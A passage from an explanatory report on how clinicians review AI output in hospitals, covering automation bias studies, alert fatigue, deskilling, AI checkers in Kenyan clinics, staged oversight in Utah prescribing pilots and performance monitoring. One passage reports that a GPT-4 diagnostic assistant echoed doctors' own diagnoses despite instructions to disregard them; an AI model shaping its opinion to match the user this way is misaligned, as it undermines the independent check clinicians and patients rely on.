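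Reviewers rated no discrepancy in the 117 final records as seriously consequential, so the errors that got through were mostly minor. But the trial was too small to rule out rare serious errors. Even with none in 58 AI-drafted records, the true rate could be as high as about 5%. Families who received the AI-assisted documents understood them about as well as the other families.

Human review can also work much better than this. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition often produces a word that makes no sense in context, which a reader can spot from the note alone. A language model is more likely to produce a wrong sentence that reads well.

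### Images and heart tracings

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 pathology professionals, most with more than 15 years of experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then repeated the task two weeks later with a real AI model's estimates on the screen. In each round, they had only ten seconds per image for half of the images.

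The researchers counted an estimate of the share of tumour cells as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value. A genetic test may need at least 25% tumour cells to work reliably, so if a pathologist overestimates the share, the laboratory may run the test on too little tumour and wrongly report that a mutation is absent.

In 38 of the 560 assessments with AI (about 7%), participants moved from a correct to an incorrect estimate in line with wrong AI output. In 29, they moved from an incorrect to a correct one. At this threshold, the AI was linked to slightly more new errors than corrections, but the estimates were closer to the truth on average. Without the time limit, the average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. Whether the tool helped depends on whether the number of incorrect estimates or the average error matters more for the patient.

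The 7% is a share of all 560 assessments, not the chance that a pathologist will follow wrong advice. In many of those assessments, the AI was right or the first estimate was already wrong, so wrong advice could not have overturned a correct estimate. By the same method, the dermatology study's rate would be 17 out of 736, or 2%, although its doctors switched to a wrong answer in 35% of the cases where they had been right and CORA was wrong. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier medical studies with rates of 6% to 11%, and the same caution applies to those figures.

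Some of the 38 changes may also have been unrelated to the AI. Pathologists often disagree about tumour percentages, and the same person can give a different estimate two weeks later. No group repeated the task without AI, so the study can't separate this ordinary variation from the tool's influence.

The experiment also shows that a person can reach the wrong conclusion without fully accepting the AI's answer. Researchers describe this with a weighted average:

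Final estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × AI estimate

Here w is the weight the person gives the AI, from 0 for ignoring it to 1 for copying it. In this study the average weight was about 0.5. Suppose a pathologist correctly estimates 20% and the AI suggests 35%. With a weight of 0.5, the pathologist's final estimate is 27.5%, which is on the wrong side of the threshold. This pull towards a number someone has already seen is called anchoring.

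Wrong reversals were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 out of 280 in each condition. But the wrong estimates were off by an average of 28 points with the countdown, compared with 19 without it. A ten-second countdown does not fully reproduce the pressure of a long list of waiting cases, so the effect could be different in a busy laboratory.

An earlier mammography experiment found much stronger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's influence on clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were always right, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell as follows:

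| Radiologists' experience | Usual accuracy | Accuracy with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these mammograms wrong. Radiologists might soon stop trusting a real product that got three of every ten suggestions wrong, so these figures probably overstate how often they would follow wrong advice from a tool they had used for months.

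The problem is older than current AI. Computers have long printed suggested diagnoses on electrocardiograms, the tracings of the heart's electrical activity. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease care, cites a study of tracings that the computer had mislabelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the label in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

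### Why clinicians accept wrong output

Clinicians follow wrong AI advice partly because most AI output is right. In the portal simulation, 14 of the 18 drafts had no planted error, so reading quickly usually had no consequences. People pay less attention to a system as it becomes more reliable, which researchers call automation complacency. Ratwani argues that people are generally poor at watching for rare faults, so a hospital shouldn't treat human review as a safeguard in every situation.

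Biro and Ratwani, in *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*, suggest several other causes. A doctor may read a draft less critically if it matches what they already expected. A draft that offers one explanation, such as a stomach virus, also makes it harder to think of a different one. Overworked clinicians may be especially ready to accept help. These causes are plausible, but the simulation did not test them separately.

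The effort of checking AI output also affects whether clinicians follow it. In another simulation that Biro and Ratwani describe, physicians took almost four and a half minutes to correct each note from an AI scribe. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify. This is a problem for record summaries, because checking one properly means reading the full record, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary.

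Adding an explanation does not reliably stop clinicians from following wrong AI advice. Chanda and colleagues cite research in which highlighted areas on medical images made radiologists quicker to accept both correct and incorrect AI diagnoses. In other research, non-experts trusted AI answers more if they came with citations, even when the citations were random. Fluent writing may have a similar effect, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that tested this directly.

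In the pathology experiment, people with more experience and more confidence in their unaided estimates relied less on the AI, but those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more. A clinician's confidence in an AI-assisted decision is therefore a poor sign that they have checked it.

Nearly all of these experiments test what happens when an AI gives wrong advice. Following that advice is called a commission error. Researchers know less about omission errors, where a clinician overlooks a problem because the tool did not flag it. For example, a nurse may worry less about a patient because no sepsis alert has appeared. The second Epic model missed at least 40% of sepsis cases at the threshold its testers used, and false reassurance from such a model could matter as much as false alarms.

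### Ignored alerts and unused advice

Clinicians also often reject correct output. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies have found algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust and override algorithms even after being told they are more accurate. The effect is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. The article also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that doctors working with AI did no better than the AI alone.

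In one randomised study, physicians who could consult GPT-4 did not reason significantly better about diagnoses than physicians with only the usual reference sources, although the model did well by itself. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites this result and a later trial that found a modest improvement. The paper argues that the benefit may depend on how well the AI's output fits into the doctor's reasoning during the consultation.

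Clinicians may also stop using a tool when they are tired. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, reports a prospective trial in which emergency doctors used an accurate AI tool less as their shifts went on. If tiredness is the reason, they lose the tool's help when they may need it most. This can be consistent with the idea that overworked clinicians rely on AI, because a tired doctor may accept a draft that is already on the screen but skip a tool that takes extra clicks to open.

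Low use does not always mean under-reliance, though. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 healthcare professionals in New York City used only 19.4% of AI-drafted replies to patients over about ten months. The software wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that received no response, and changes to its instructions raised use from 12% to 20%. Some of the unused drafts were probably unhelpful, and the professionals were right to ignore those.

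The same is true of alerts. Hospitals often track the override rate, which is the share of alerts that staff dismiss. In the earlier example, a sepsis tool produced 125 alerts, of which 30 were correct. Suppose staff dismiss 85 false alarms and 15 correct alerts. The override rate is then 80%, although 85 of the 100 dismissals were right. The problem is the 15 patients with sepsis whose alerts staff dismissed, and the override rate doesn't show how many there were.

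A nurse who sees mostly false alarms learns that the next alert is probably false too. This is called alert fatigue. It is a reasonable response to a tool with a low positive predictive value, and telling staff to take every alert seriously will not raise that value.

### Loss of skill

Reviewing AI output works only if the clinician could have recognised the right answer without the AI. If regular use of AI weakens that ability, review will gradually become less effective, even if the tool doesn't change. Medical Economics reports that researchers have already documented this loss among endoscopists, the doctors who perform colonoscopies.

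A 2025 paper by Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. They looked only at colonoscopies done without AI. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these procedures before the tool arrived and in 22.4% afterwards.

A fall of six percentage points is large enough to matter, since a missed adenoma may later become a cancer. But the study compared two periods and did not randomise endoscopists to work with or without AI. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients in the second period could explain part of the fall. The doctors may also have grown used to the tool and paid less attention when it was off. That would be easier to reverse than a true loss of skill.

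The study left out the colonoscopies done with AI, so it does not show that patients were worse off overall. If the tool helps endoscopists find more adenomas and is always available, patients could benefit even as unaided skill declines. The decline matters most when the tool is wrong or the hospital has to switch it off.

### How a tool can help on average and still cause new errors

In the dermatology study, doctors corrected 110 wrong answers after seeing CORA's advice but changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones, a net gain of 87 correct answers out of 736. Wrong advice can't explain six of the new errors, because CORA had agreed with the doctor's correct answer. If these had been real patients, the people helped and the people harmed would have been different, so the average improvement would not have helped those whose doctors dropped a correct diagnosis.

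The net effect of a tool's advice is roughly:

Change in accuracy = (share of cases where the clinician is wrong and the AI is right × relative AI reliance) − (share of cases where the clinician is right and the AI is wrong × (1 − relative self-reliance))

In the dermatology study, the first part is 23.2% × 64.3%, or 14.9 percentage points, and the second is 6.5% × 35.4%, or 2.3 points. The difference is a gain of 12.6 points. Subtracting the six unexplained errors gives the 11.8 points that the researchers observed.

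The formula also shows why the same tool can help one group of clinicians and hurt another. Suppose an AI is right in 85% of cases, its mistakes are unrelated to the clinician's, and clinicians respond to it as the dermatology doctors did. For every 1,000 cases:

| Clinician's accuracy alone | Errors corrected | New errors | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 164 | 37 | +127 |
| 90% | 55 | 48 | +7 |
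| 95% | 27 | 50 | −23 |

Experts make fewer mistakes for the AI to correct, and wrong advice can turn more of their correct answers into errors. They may resist wrong advice better than this example assumes, as the most experienced radiologists did in the mammography experiment. But a hospital that tests a tool on junior doctors shouldn't assume that its specialists will benefit as well.

Newer models are more accurate than those in most of these experiments, so they should give wrong advice in a smaller share of cases. That would improve the net effect for every group, unless clinicians become much less likely to notice the remaining errors.

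### How many errors get past the clinician

A hospital can estimate how many AI errors survive human review with a simple formula:

Uncaught errors = outputs × error rate × miss rate

For the scribe pilot at the University of California, Davis, the first two terms give about 400 drafts with a potentially serious error. If doctors missed two-thirds of these errors, as they did with the replies to patients, about 270 would remain after review. If they missed 12%, the share that remained in the speech recognition research, about 50 would remain. Neither miss rate comes from AI scribes, so these numbers only indicate a plausible range.

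The result depends heavily on what counts as an error. In the MedStar scribe simulation, two physicians, each paired with a researcher playing the patient, read out scripts of 11 real consultations while two AI scribes took notes. The physicians then edited the drafts. The researchers found 127 errors in 44 draft notes, or about 2.9 per note, with omissions the most common. At that rate, even if doctors caught nine out of ten errors, about 290 would remain in every 1,000 notes, although many would be trivial.

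It is also better to count each kind of error separately. The model in the discharge trial made equal numbers of unsupported additions and abbreviation errors. After review, 4 of the additions and 16 of the abbreviation errors remained. The final documents therefore contained four times as many abbreviation errors as unsupported additions, a difference that a hospital checking only the drafts would miss.

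Vendors usually publish error rates for AI drafts. The miss rate, meaning the share of those errors that staff fail to catch, is harder to find because it depends on the hospital's own staff. Counting their edits is not enough to measure it. Yesil recommends comparing the original drafts with the signed versions to see which errors remain.

The error rate and the miss rate can also move in opposite directions. Suppose a hospital's AI writes 10,000 drafts a month, 4% contain a serious error and clinicians miss 30% of those errors. That leaves 120 uncaught errors. An update then halves the error rate to 2%, but clinicians come to trust the tool more and miss 50%. The hospital now has 100 uncaught errors a month, only about 17% fewer than before the update.

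## Designing human review that catches errors

A signature on an AI-drafted note shows that a clinician had the chance to correct it, but not whether they would have noticed a mistake. Hospitals can measure the catch rate of their review process, which is the share of errors in AI output that reviewers find and correct. They can compare signed notes with the original drafts, and they can also give staff test drafts with known errors, as researchers did in the portal-message simulation.

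Review also takes time, and a hospital can estimate how much it spends on each error caught:

Minutes per error caught = minutes of review per output ÷ (error rate × catch rate)

Suppose a doctor spends one minute reviewing each draft, 4% of drafts contain a serious error, and the doctor catches half of those errors. The doctor then spends 50 minutes on review for each error caught. If a better model cuts the error rate to 0.4%, that time rises to more than eight hours, even if the doctor stays just as alert. A hospital can reduce it by raising the share of errors caught, or by concentrating review on outputs where errors are most likely or most dangerous.

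### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

The clinician can record a diagnosis or scan reading before the software shows its own. If the two differ, the clinician knows where to look again and has their own answer to defend.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared showing doctors the AI's analysis before they answered with showing it afterwards. Seventy US doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Twenty-seven saw the AI's analysis first. The other 43 answered using the usual reference sources, pasted their answers into the AI and could then revise them. The AI also compared its reasoning with the doctor's.

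Doctors who answered before seeing the AI's analysis scored 75%, then 82% after seeing it. Those who saw the analysis first scored 85%. The three-point gap between 82% and 85% could easily be chance, because the trial was large enough to detect only differences of about ten points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, a difference that is less likely to be chance.

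The trial did not test how well doctors catch errors, so its result may not count against having doctors decide before they see the AI's answer. The researchers planted no errors in the AI's answers, and the AI alone scored close to 90%, so doctors who relied on it usually did well. Even so, when doctors revised their answers after seeing the AI's, their scores for diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases.

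The AI's second opinion also appeared to be influenced by the doctor's answer, even though the model was instructed to disregard it. In a sample of cases where the doctor had answered first, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. Software could avoid this by saving the doctor's answer and withholding it from the model until the model has produced its own.

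Having doctors answer before seeing the AI's answer added about a minute per case, or a minute and a half among doctors who followed the instructions fully. That is little time to spend on a difficult diagnosis. Answering first is less practical for a scribe's note, because the doctor would have to write their own note to compare with the draft.

### Explanations and links to the source

An explanation is meant to let the clinician check the AI's reasoning as well as its answer. With medical images, the software often highlights the areas that most influenced its output. If it highlights something irrelevant to the disease, the clinician should be suspicious of the output.

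Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this idea in a trial published in 2023. They showed 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. Some of the AI predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Their accuracy then changed as follows:

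| AI advice | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered only about two of the eleven points lost to biased advice, and that gain could be due to chance. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour said that clinicians must understand what an explanation means before it can help them.

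The trial used image models from 2022, but later evidence is not much more encouraging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone and 87.7% with AI predictions. Adding explanations raised this to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement. Some studies that favour explanations can't show whether they help reviewers catch AI errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for example, tested only correct advice.

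Written explanations carry an extra risk because they can persuade reviewers to accept wrong output. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with its diagnoses, even though the explanations themselves contained errors.

Links to source text give the clinician something more concrete to check. Clicking a sentence in a note opens the part of the transcript or record it came from, so a hallucinated allergy should lead to a passage that doesn't mention one. The clinician still has to read the passage, since citations can make a wrong answer more convincing. Checking everything is also slow. At five seconds per link, a 60-statement summary, about the average in the Mount Sinai study, would take five minutes.

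Links help much less with omissions, because a missing sentence has no link to click. This is a serious limit for scribes. Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, tested seven products on eight recorded consultations and found that omissions were the dominant type of error. To expose omissions, the software would have to list the parts of the conversation that the note leaves out.

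### Showing uncertainty

A tool can also mark its lowest-confidence statements or decline to answer. The confidence it shows needs to be calibrated, so that statements marked as 90% certain are right about 90% of the time. Bokov and colleagues cite research in which medical language models became more reliable when they could abstain from uncertain decisions, but this does not show that clinicians catch more of the remaining errors.

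Marking some statements as doubtful may make reviewers trust the others more. Suppose reviewers catch 50% of errors without warnings, but with warnings they catch 80% of the errors in marked statements and 30% of the rest. The warnings then help only if they cover more than 40% of the errors. The overall catch rate rises to 65% if they cover 70% of the errors and falls to 40% if they cover 20%. A hospital should find out what share of real errors the warnings cover before relying on them.

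### AI that checks the clinician's work

Having the AI check the clinician's work avoids asking a person to watch for rare faults. The clinician makes the decisions, and the AI interrupts only if it finds a mistake that seems serious. The best evidence for this approach comes from Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Kenya. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship.

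Penda's first AI checker ran only when a clinician pressed a button, and a clinician who doesn't suspect a mistake has little reason to press it. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that clinicians used the checker in 46.8% of 78,366 consultations.

The next version ran in the background whenever the clinician finished an important part of the record. A green tick meant no concerns, and a yellow bell marked advice that the clinician could ignore. A red alert marked a safety-critical problem. The clinician had to acknowledge the alert before continuing but could leave the decision unchanged.

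*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where about half of the clinicians had an AI decision support tool. Independent physicians rated a sample of the records without knowing which group each came from. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool, or about one treatment error avoided for every 14 visits. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

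Requiring clinicians to acknowledge red alerts achieved little by itself. At first, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, both in the group that saw the alerts and in the comparison group, where the software recorded them silently. Penda then made the tool faster, coached clinicians individually and showed them how their figures compared with their colleagues'. The share fell to about 20% in the group with the tool and stayed near 40% in the comparison group. Because the software and the coaching changed at around the same time, the study can't separate their effects.

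The timing of the check and the threshold for alerts also mattered. Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Early versions raised too many red alerts about missing medical history, so Penda loosened the threshold for those alerts to prevent alert fatigue.

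The physicians found a treatment error in about a third of the visits that ended with a green rating for treatment. This figure is rough because they often disagreed about what counted as an error, but it is high enough that clinicians shouldn't treat a green rating as confirmation that the care was right.

A later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and analysed outcomes for 9,347 of their patients. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore found no clear benefit to patients, although it could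 have missed a modest one because so few treatments failed.

An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It judged the AI's advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered 72% of these decisions unjustified, which suggests that clinicians ignored a lot of good advice. The tool added little time to consultations, which had a median length of 11 minutes in both groups.

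### A second model as checker

The Kenyan tool checked human decisions, but a hospital could similarly use a second model to check AI drafts. It would compare an AI scribe's note with the recording and alert the doctor only to errors that could affect care.

The evidence for a separate verification step is less direct. Bokov and colleagues cite a study in which such a step moderately improved diagnosis, depending on the model. They also cite a comparison in which systems of several cooperating medical models were only moderately more accurate than single models, but processed more than ten times as much text and took more than twice as long. Delay can make a checker useless in a short consultation, so Penda chose a faster model over more capable but slower ones.

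The benefit also depends on whether the second model misses different errors from the doctor. If the doctor misses half of the errors and the checker catches 60% of those, 20% of the original errors remain. If the checker misses the same plausible errors as the doctor, close to 50% remain. A checker built on the same model as the scribe may also be prone to the same mistakes.

### Confirming drugs and doses

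Software can refuse to let a doctor sign a note until they have confirmed each drug, dose and allergy. This focuses attention on a few items where a mistake is dangerous, and might add only seconds per item. But Penda's experience suggests that people can acknowledge a warning without acting on it, and doctors could quickly start clicking "confirm" out of habit.

A stronger version would leave the dose blank and ask the doctor to enter it, so that the software can compare the two values. This takes longer, and none of the trials described here tested it. It is often safer to display facts directly from the record than to have the model write them, as the Taiwanese handover team did with vital signs.

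### Training and time

General training in AI is not enough. Doctors in the Pakistani trial had 20 hours of it and still did worse when given faulty recommendations. Penda's coaching was more specific because it used real alerts from the clinics and each clinician's own results, but the clinicians who left the most red alerts unresolved had regressed by the end of the study. Joyce and colleagues suggest that hospitals could require formal credentials for high-risk tools, retrain users when necessary and remove access for serious misuse.

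Trained reviewers also need enough time. In the multisite study, scribes saved 13.4 minutes per eight hours of scheduled patient time. For a doctor who sees 20 patients in that time, this is 40 seconds per patient, so checking each note for 40 seconds longer would use up the saving. A hospital that buys a scribe to fit in more appointments may be filling time that its doctors need for review.

Doctors vary widely in how many of their AI-drafted notes they correct. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a 2026 survey that included 141 UK general practitioners who used AI scribes, 41% said they corrected nearly all of their notes, while 16% said they corrected no more than a tenth. Some of those who correct few notes may have better notes, but others may be checking less.

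A hospital could limit how many drafts a clinician reviews in a session or set aside time for the work. None of these trials tested such a limit, so the right number is unknown. Measuring the share of errors clinicians catch at the start and end of a shift would help a hospital set its own limit.

### Matching review to risk

Joyce and colleagues recommend basing the amount of human review on risk, and accept that not every output needs it. The hospital has to consider how likely an error is, how much harm it could do and whether someone could reverse it in time. A wrong appointment time may only need correcting later, but a doctor should check a blood thinner dose before the patient receives it.

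Risk can also vary within one tool. In the UK survey, 38% of scribe users said errors were more common when several patients or carers were in the room, and 35% said they were more common when patients had complex histories. A clinic could have those notes checked more thoroughly.

Hospitals can also start with strict review and loosen it as evidence builds up. Utah is trying this outside hospitals with an AI from Nolla Health that issues first prescriptions for acne. According to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, the pilot has three stages:

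| Stage | What a physician checks |
|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Every prescription, before approval |
| Up to the 500th patient | Decisions, after the fact |
| After that | A weekly sample |

The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, which limits the harm from a wrong choice. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's 12-month agreement with the company, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), waives certain rules but is not an endorsement of the technology.

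An earlier Utah pilot, run by the company Doctronic, uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes real-time review for the first 250 patients and later review for the next 1,000. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, describes review of the first 250 renewals in each drug class, followed by random checks of about 10%. Counting by drug class is safer because 250 patients overall could include very few who take a less common drug.

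Doctronic published results from the first five months of its pilot while the pilot was still in its first stage. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI's decisions generally matched those of physicians. However, the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has since started an independent review.

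Early stages like these can reveal common faults but not rare ones. If physicians find no serious errors in the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, or about 0.6% if they find none in 500. The first patients may also differ from later ones, and a software update could make the early results outdated. A hospital that copies this approach should restart the count after a major update and loosen review only if the results are good, however many patients it has treated.

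A weekly sample can take a long time to reveal a fault. Suppose the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a week, a fault affects five of them, and a physician checks 50. The sample has about a 23% chance of including any of the five, so on average the fault would continue for more than four weeks before the physician saw an affected prescription, and the physician might still miss the error.

Physicians would miss some errors even if they checked every prescription. If a patient forgets to mention an allergy, the physician who reads the same answers as the AI won't know about it either. A sample of prescriptions also leaves out patients whom the AI wrongly turned away. Finding these problems requires following up with patients and checking refusals separately.

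### Should a person always review the output?

Physicians' groups warned that the Doctronic pilot's renewals without a doctor put patients at risk (Fortune, 2026). The case for human review is strongest when the clinician has information the model lacks. A doctor can examine the patient, notice that an answer sounds unlikely and ask again. Clinicians can also catch plain mistakes. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, one doctor pointed out that the AI had reported a fever in a patient whose temperature was only 99.6°F.

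Critics such as Ratwani reply that people are bad at watching for rare errors, so a rule requiring review may reassure people more than it protects them. Some recent results also suggest that people can make good AI output worse. In *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 250 physicians wrote treatment plans for difficult cases. They scored about 13 points higher out of 100 with the AI tool than without help, but the tool's own plans scored 19 points higher than the plans physicians wrote with it. Medical Economics cites a study in which an OpenAI model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians managed 15.9% on a subset of them.

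These comparisons are limited evidence against human review because they used written cases, in which someone had already gathered and selected the facts. The lung cancer score also measured how fully each plan covered what experts expected, not whether a patient would do better. But the comparisons do undermine the assumption that a clinician's changes always make AI output safer, as does the Kenyan panel's low opinion of how clinicians handled good alerts.

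Clinicians contribute most when they make decisions using information the model lacks, and least when they skim fluent text for occasional mistakes. Hospitals therefore have good reason to keep people in charge of consequential decisions, but no good reason to assume that review makes an unreliable tool safe. If tests show that clinicians catch half of a tool's dangerous errors, the hospital should approve the tool only if later safeguards can deal with the other half.

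## How hospitals monitor AI tools in use

Monitoring means checking how an AI tool performs on a hospital's own patients for as long as the hospital uses it. It can reveal faults that individual clinicians are unlikely to notice, such as a gradual fall in accuracy or a serious error in one of every fifty notes. Hospitals do much of this work before launch, when they can still record what happens without the tool.

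### Preparing before launch

A hospital first needs a list of the AI tools it uses. Joyce and colleagues recommend a central, searchable inventory, and report that many health systems already keep one. A typical entry gives the tool's purpose, vendor, data inputs, current version and known risks, as well as who is accountable for it and how the hospital monitors it. In *Making AI Safety Routine*, Bhagavathula and Williams (2026) also propose linking each version to patients' outcomes, so that staff can see whether outcomes changed after an update. Vendors sometimes add AI to software a hospital already owns, so the hospital has to keep asking them about new AI features.

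The next step is to test the tool on local patients. One way is to run it silently, so that it produces scores that clinicians don't see. The results show whether the tool works at this hospital and give a baseline for later comparison.

Hospitals need enough cases to set a useful baseline. If a sepsis model catches 60% of 50 cases, its true sensitivity could plausibly be between about 46% and 74%. With 200 cases, the range narrows to about 53% to 67%, but a hospital that sees two cases a week would need nearly two years to collect them.

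The hospital then chooses what to measure, which results will trigger action, and what that action will be. For example, if fewer than 15% of a tool's alerts are correct for two weeks running, the model owner might have to investigate within two days. Joyce and colleagues recommend setting these thresholds before launch and having the tool overseen by people who did not introduce it. Both are good advice, because staff who have put months of work into a tool may be tempted to explain away a bad result.

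A hospital has to name someone to read the monitoring results, and name a replacement when that person changes jobs. Otherwise a dashboard can show a problem for months without anyone acting on it.

Hospitals can't monitor every tool equally closely. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) advise in *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* (2025) that hospitals check tools that inform clinical decisions more often than those that help with administration or documentation. This is sensible for most administrative software but seems too relaxed for AI scribes. At the University of California, Davis, doctors found potentially serious errors in about one in twenty of their scribe's drafts.

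A hospital can have a better developed process for approving AI tools before launch than for monitoring them afterwards. At Bryan Health, a US health system that Joyce and colleagues describe, five specialist groups have each written 12 questions for assessing a proposed tool, but staff were still working out the criteria for overseeing tools in use.

### Measuring a prediction model

Discrimination is a model's ability to give higher scores to patients who have or will develop a condition than to other patients. The usual measure is the AUC. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match actual outcomes. If a model gives 200 patients a risk of about 10%, about 20 of them should develop the condition. If 40 do, the model is underestimating their risk by half.

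A hospital needs both measures because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose an update halves every patient's predicted risk. The AUC stays the same, but an alert set at 10% risk now goes off only for patients the old version scored at 20% or more. Staff would get fewer alerts and miss more cases.

The alert rate, the share of patients the tool flags, is a crude measure, but it is available the same day. A sudden drop may mean that laboratory results have stopped reaching the model. It can't show whether the alerts are correct, and checking the flagged patients doesn't reveal the cases the tool missed. To find those, the hospital has to look for the condition among all its patients.

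A hospital also has to repeat these checks for different groups of patients. UC Davis Health did this with a model that predicted which of its 160,000 patients would need an emergency visit or unplanned hospital admission in the next 12 months. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework to a Population Health Predictive Model* describes how the team compared predicted with actual visits and admissions by race and ethnicity, gender, and the level of deprivation where patients lived.

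Comparing a tool's performance across patient groups is difficult when some groups are small. If a sepsis tool catches four of ten cases in one group, its sensitivity of 40% looks much worse than the usual 60%. But with so few cases, the true figure could be from about 12% to 74%. The hospital may have to combine data from several years or several hospitals before it can tell a real gap from chance.

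### Control charts

Every measure varies from week to week, so the person reading the results needs a way to tell ordinary variation from a real change. A control chart plots the measure over time, with a line for its usual average and a limit on either side. For a percentage, the standard limits are:

Limits = average ± 3 × √[average × (1 − average) ÷ number of cases]

If nothing has changed, about 99.7% of results should fall between them. Take the earlier example of a sepsis tool with 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and suppose the hospital sees 1,000 patients a week. Sepsis then falls from 5% of patients to 2%, which makes the alerts much less reliable. The two charts would look like this:

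| Measure | Usual result | Limits | Expected result after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts per week | 125 | 94 to 156 | 110 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 24% | 12% to 36% | 11% |

The number of alerts stays well within its limits, so a hospital that tracked only that number could easily miss the problem. The share of correct alerts falls just below its lower limit, so the chart has slightly more than a 50% chance of showing the change in any one week. But the hospital can calculate that share only after someone confirms which flagged patients had sepsis.

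Many hospitals add a second rule to catch slow drift, such as investigating when eight results in a row fall on the same side of the average. In this example, that rule would detect the lower alert count after about 11 weeks on average.

Control charts also produce false alarms. A chart updated weekly with these limits should produce a false alarm about every seven years. A hospital with ten tools and five charts per tool would get one about every seven weeks, which is manageable if the first response is a quick check of the data. With several hundred charts, the people monitoring the tools could develop alert fatigue.

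### Late outcomes

Some predictions take a long time to check. The UC Davis team used patient data up to October 2021, then needed another year of hospital records to see who had been admitted or visited an emergency department. If a model like this became inaccurate today, the hospital would not have the full evidence for a year.

A hospital can watch for changes in an AI model's inputs and scores. If the average age of the patients rises, or a blood test is suddenly missing from half of the records, the model may need checking. These changes are only warning signs, because a model can keep working well when the patients change. It can also fail while its inputs look normal.

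### When good treatment makes a tool look wrong

An AI tool that predicts deterioration appears less accurate when doctors respond to its alerts and prevent the deterioration. For example, a tool might flag 100 patients, 60 of whom would deteriorate without extra treatment. If doctors prevent 40 of these deteriorations, the hospital's records will show that only 20 of the flagged patients deteriorated. The tool will appear to have been right about 20% of them rather than 60%.

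When an alert prompts treatment that prevents the predicted harm, it can look like a false alarm, and a hospital could switch off a useful tool as a result. Retraining the model on the same records could be worse, since the new version might learn that these patients are at low risk when they did well because of the alert. Conversely, false sepsis alarms can be counted as correct because they prompted treatment.

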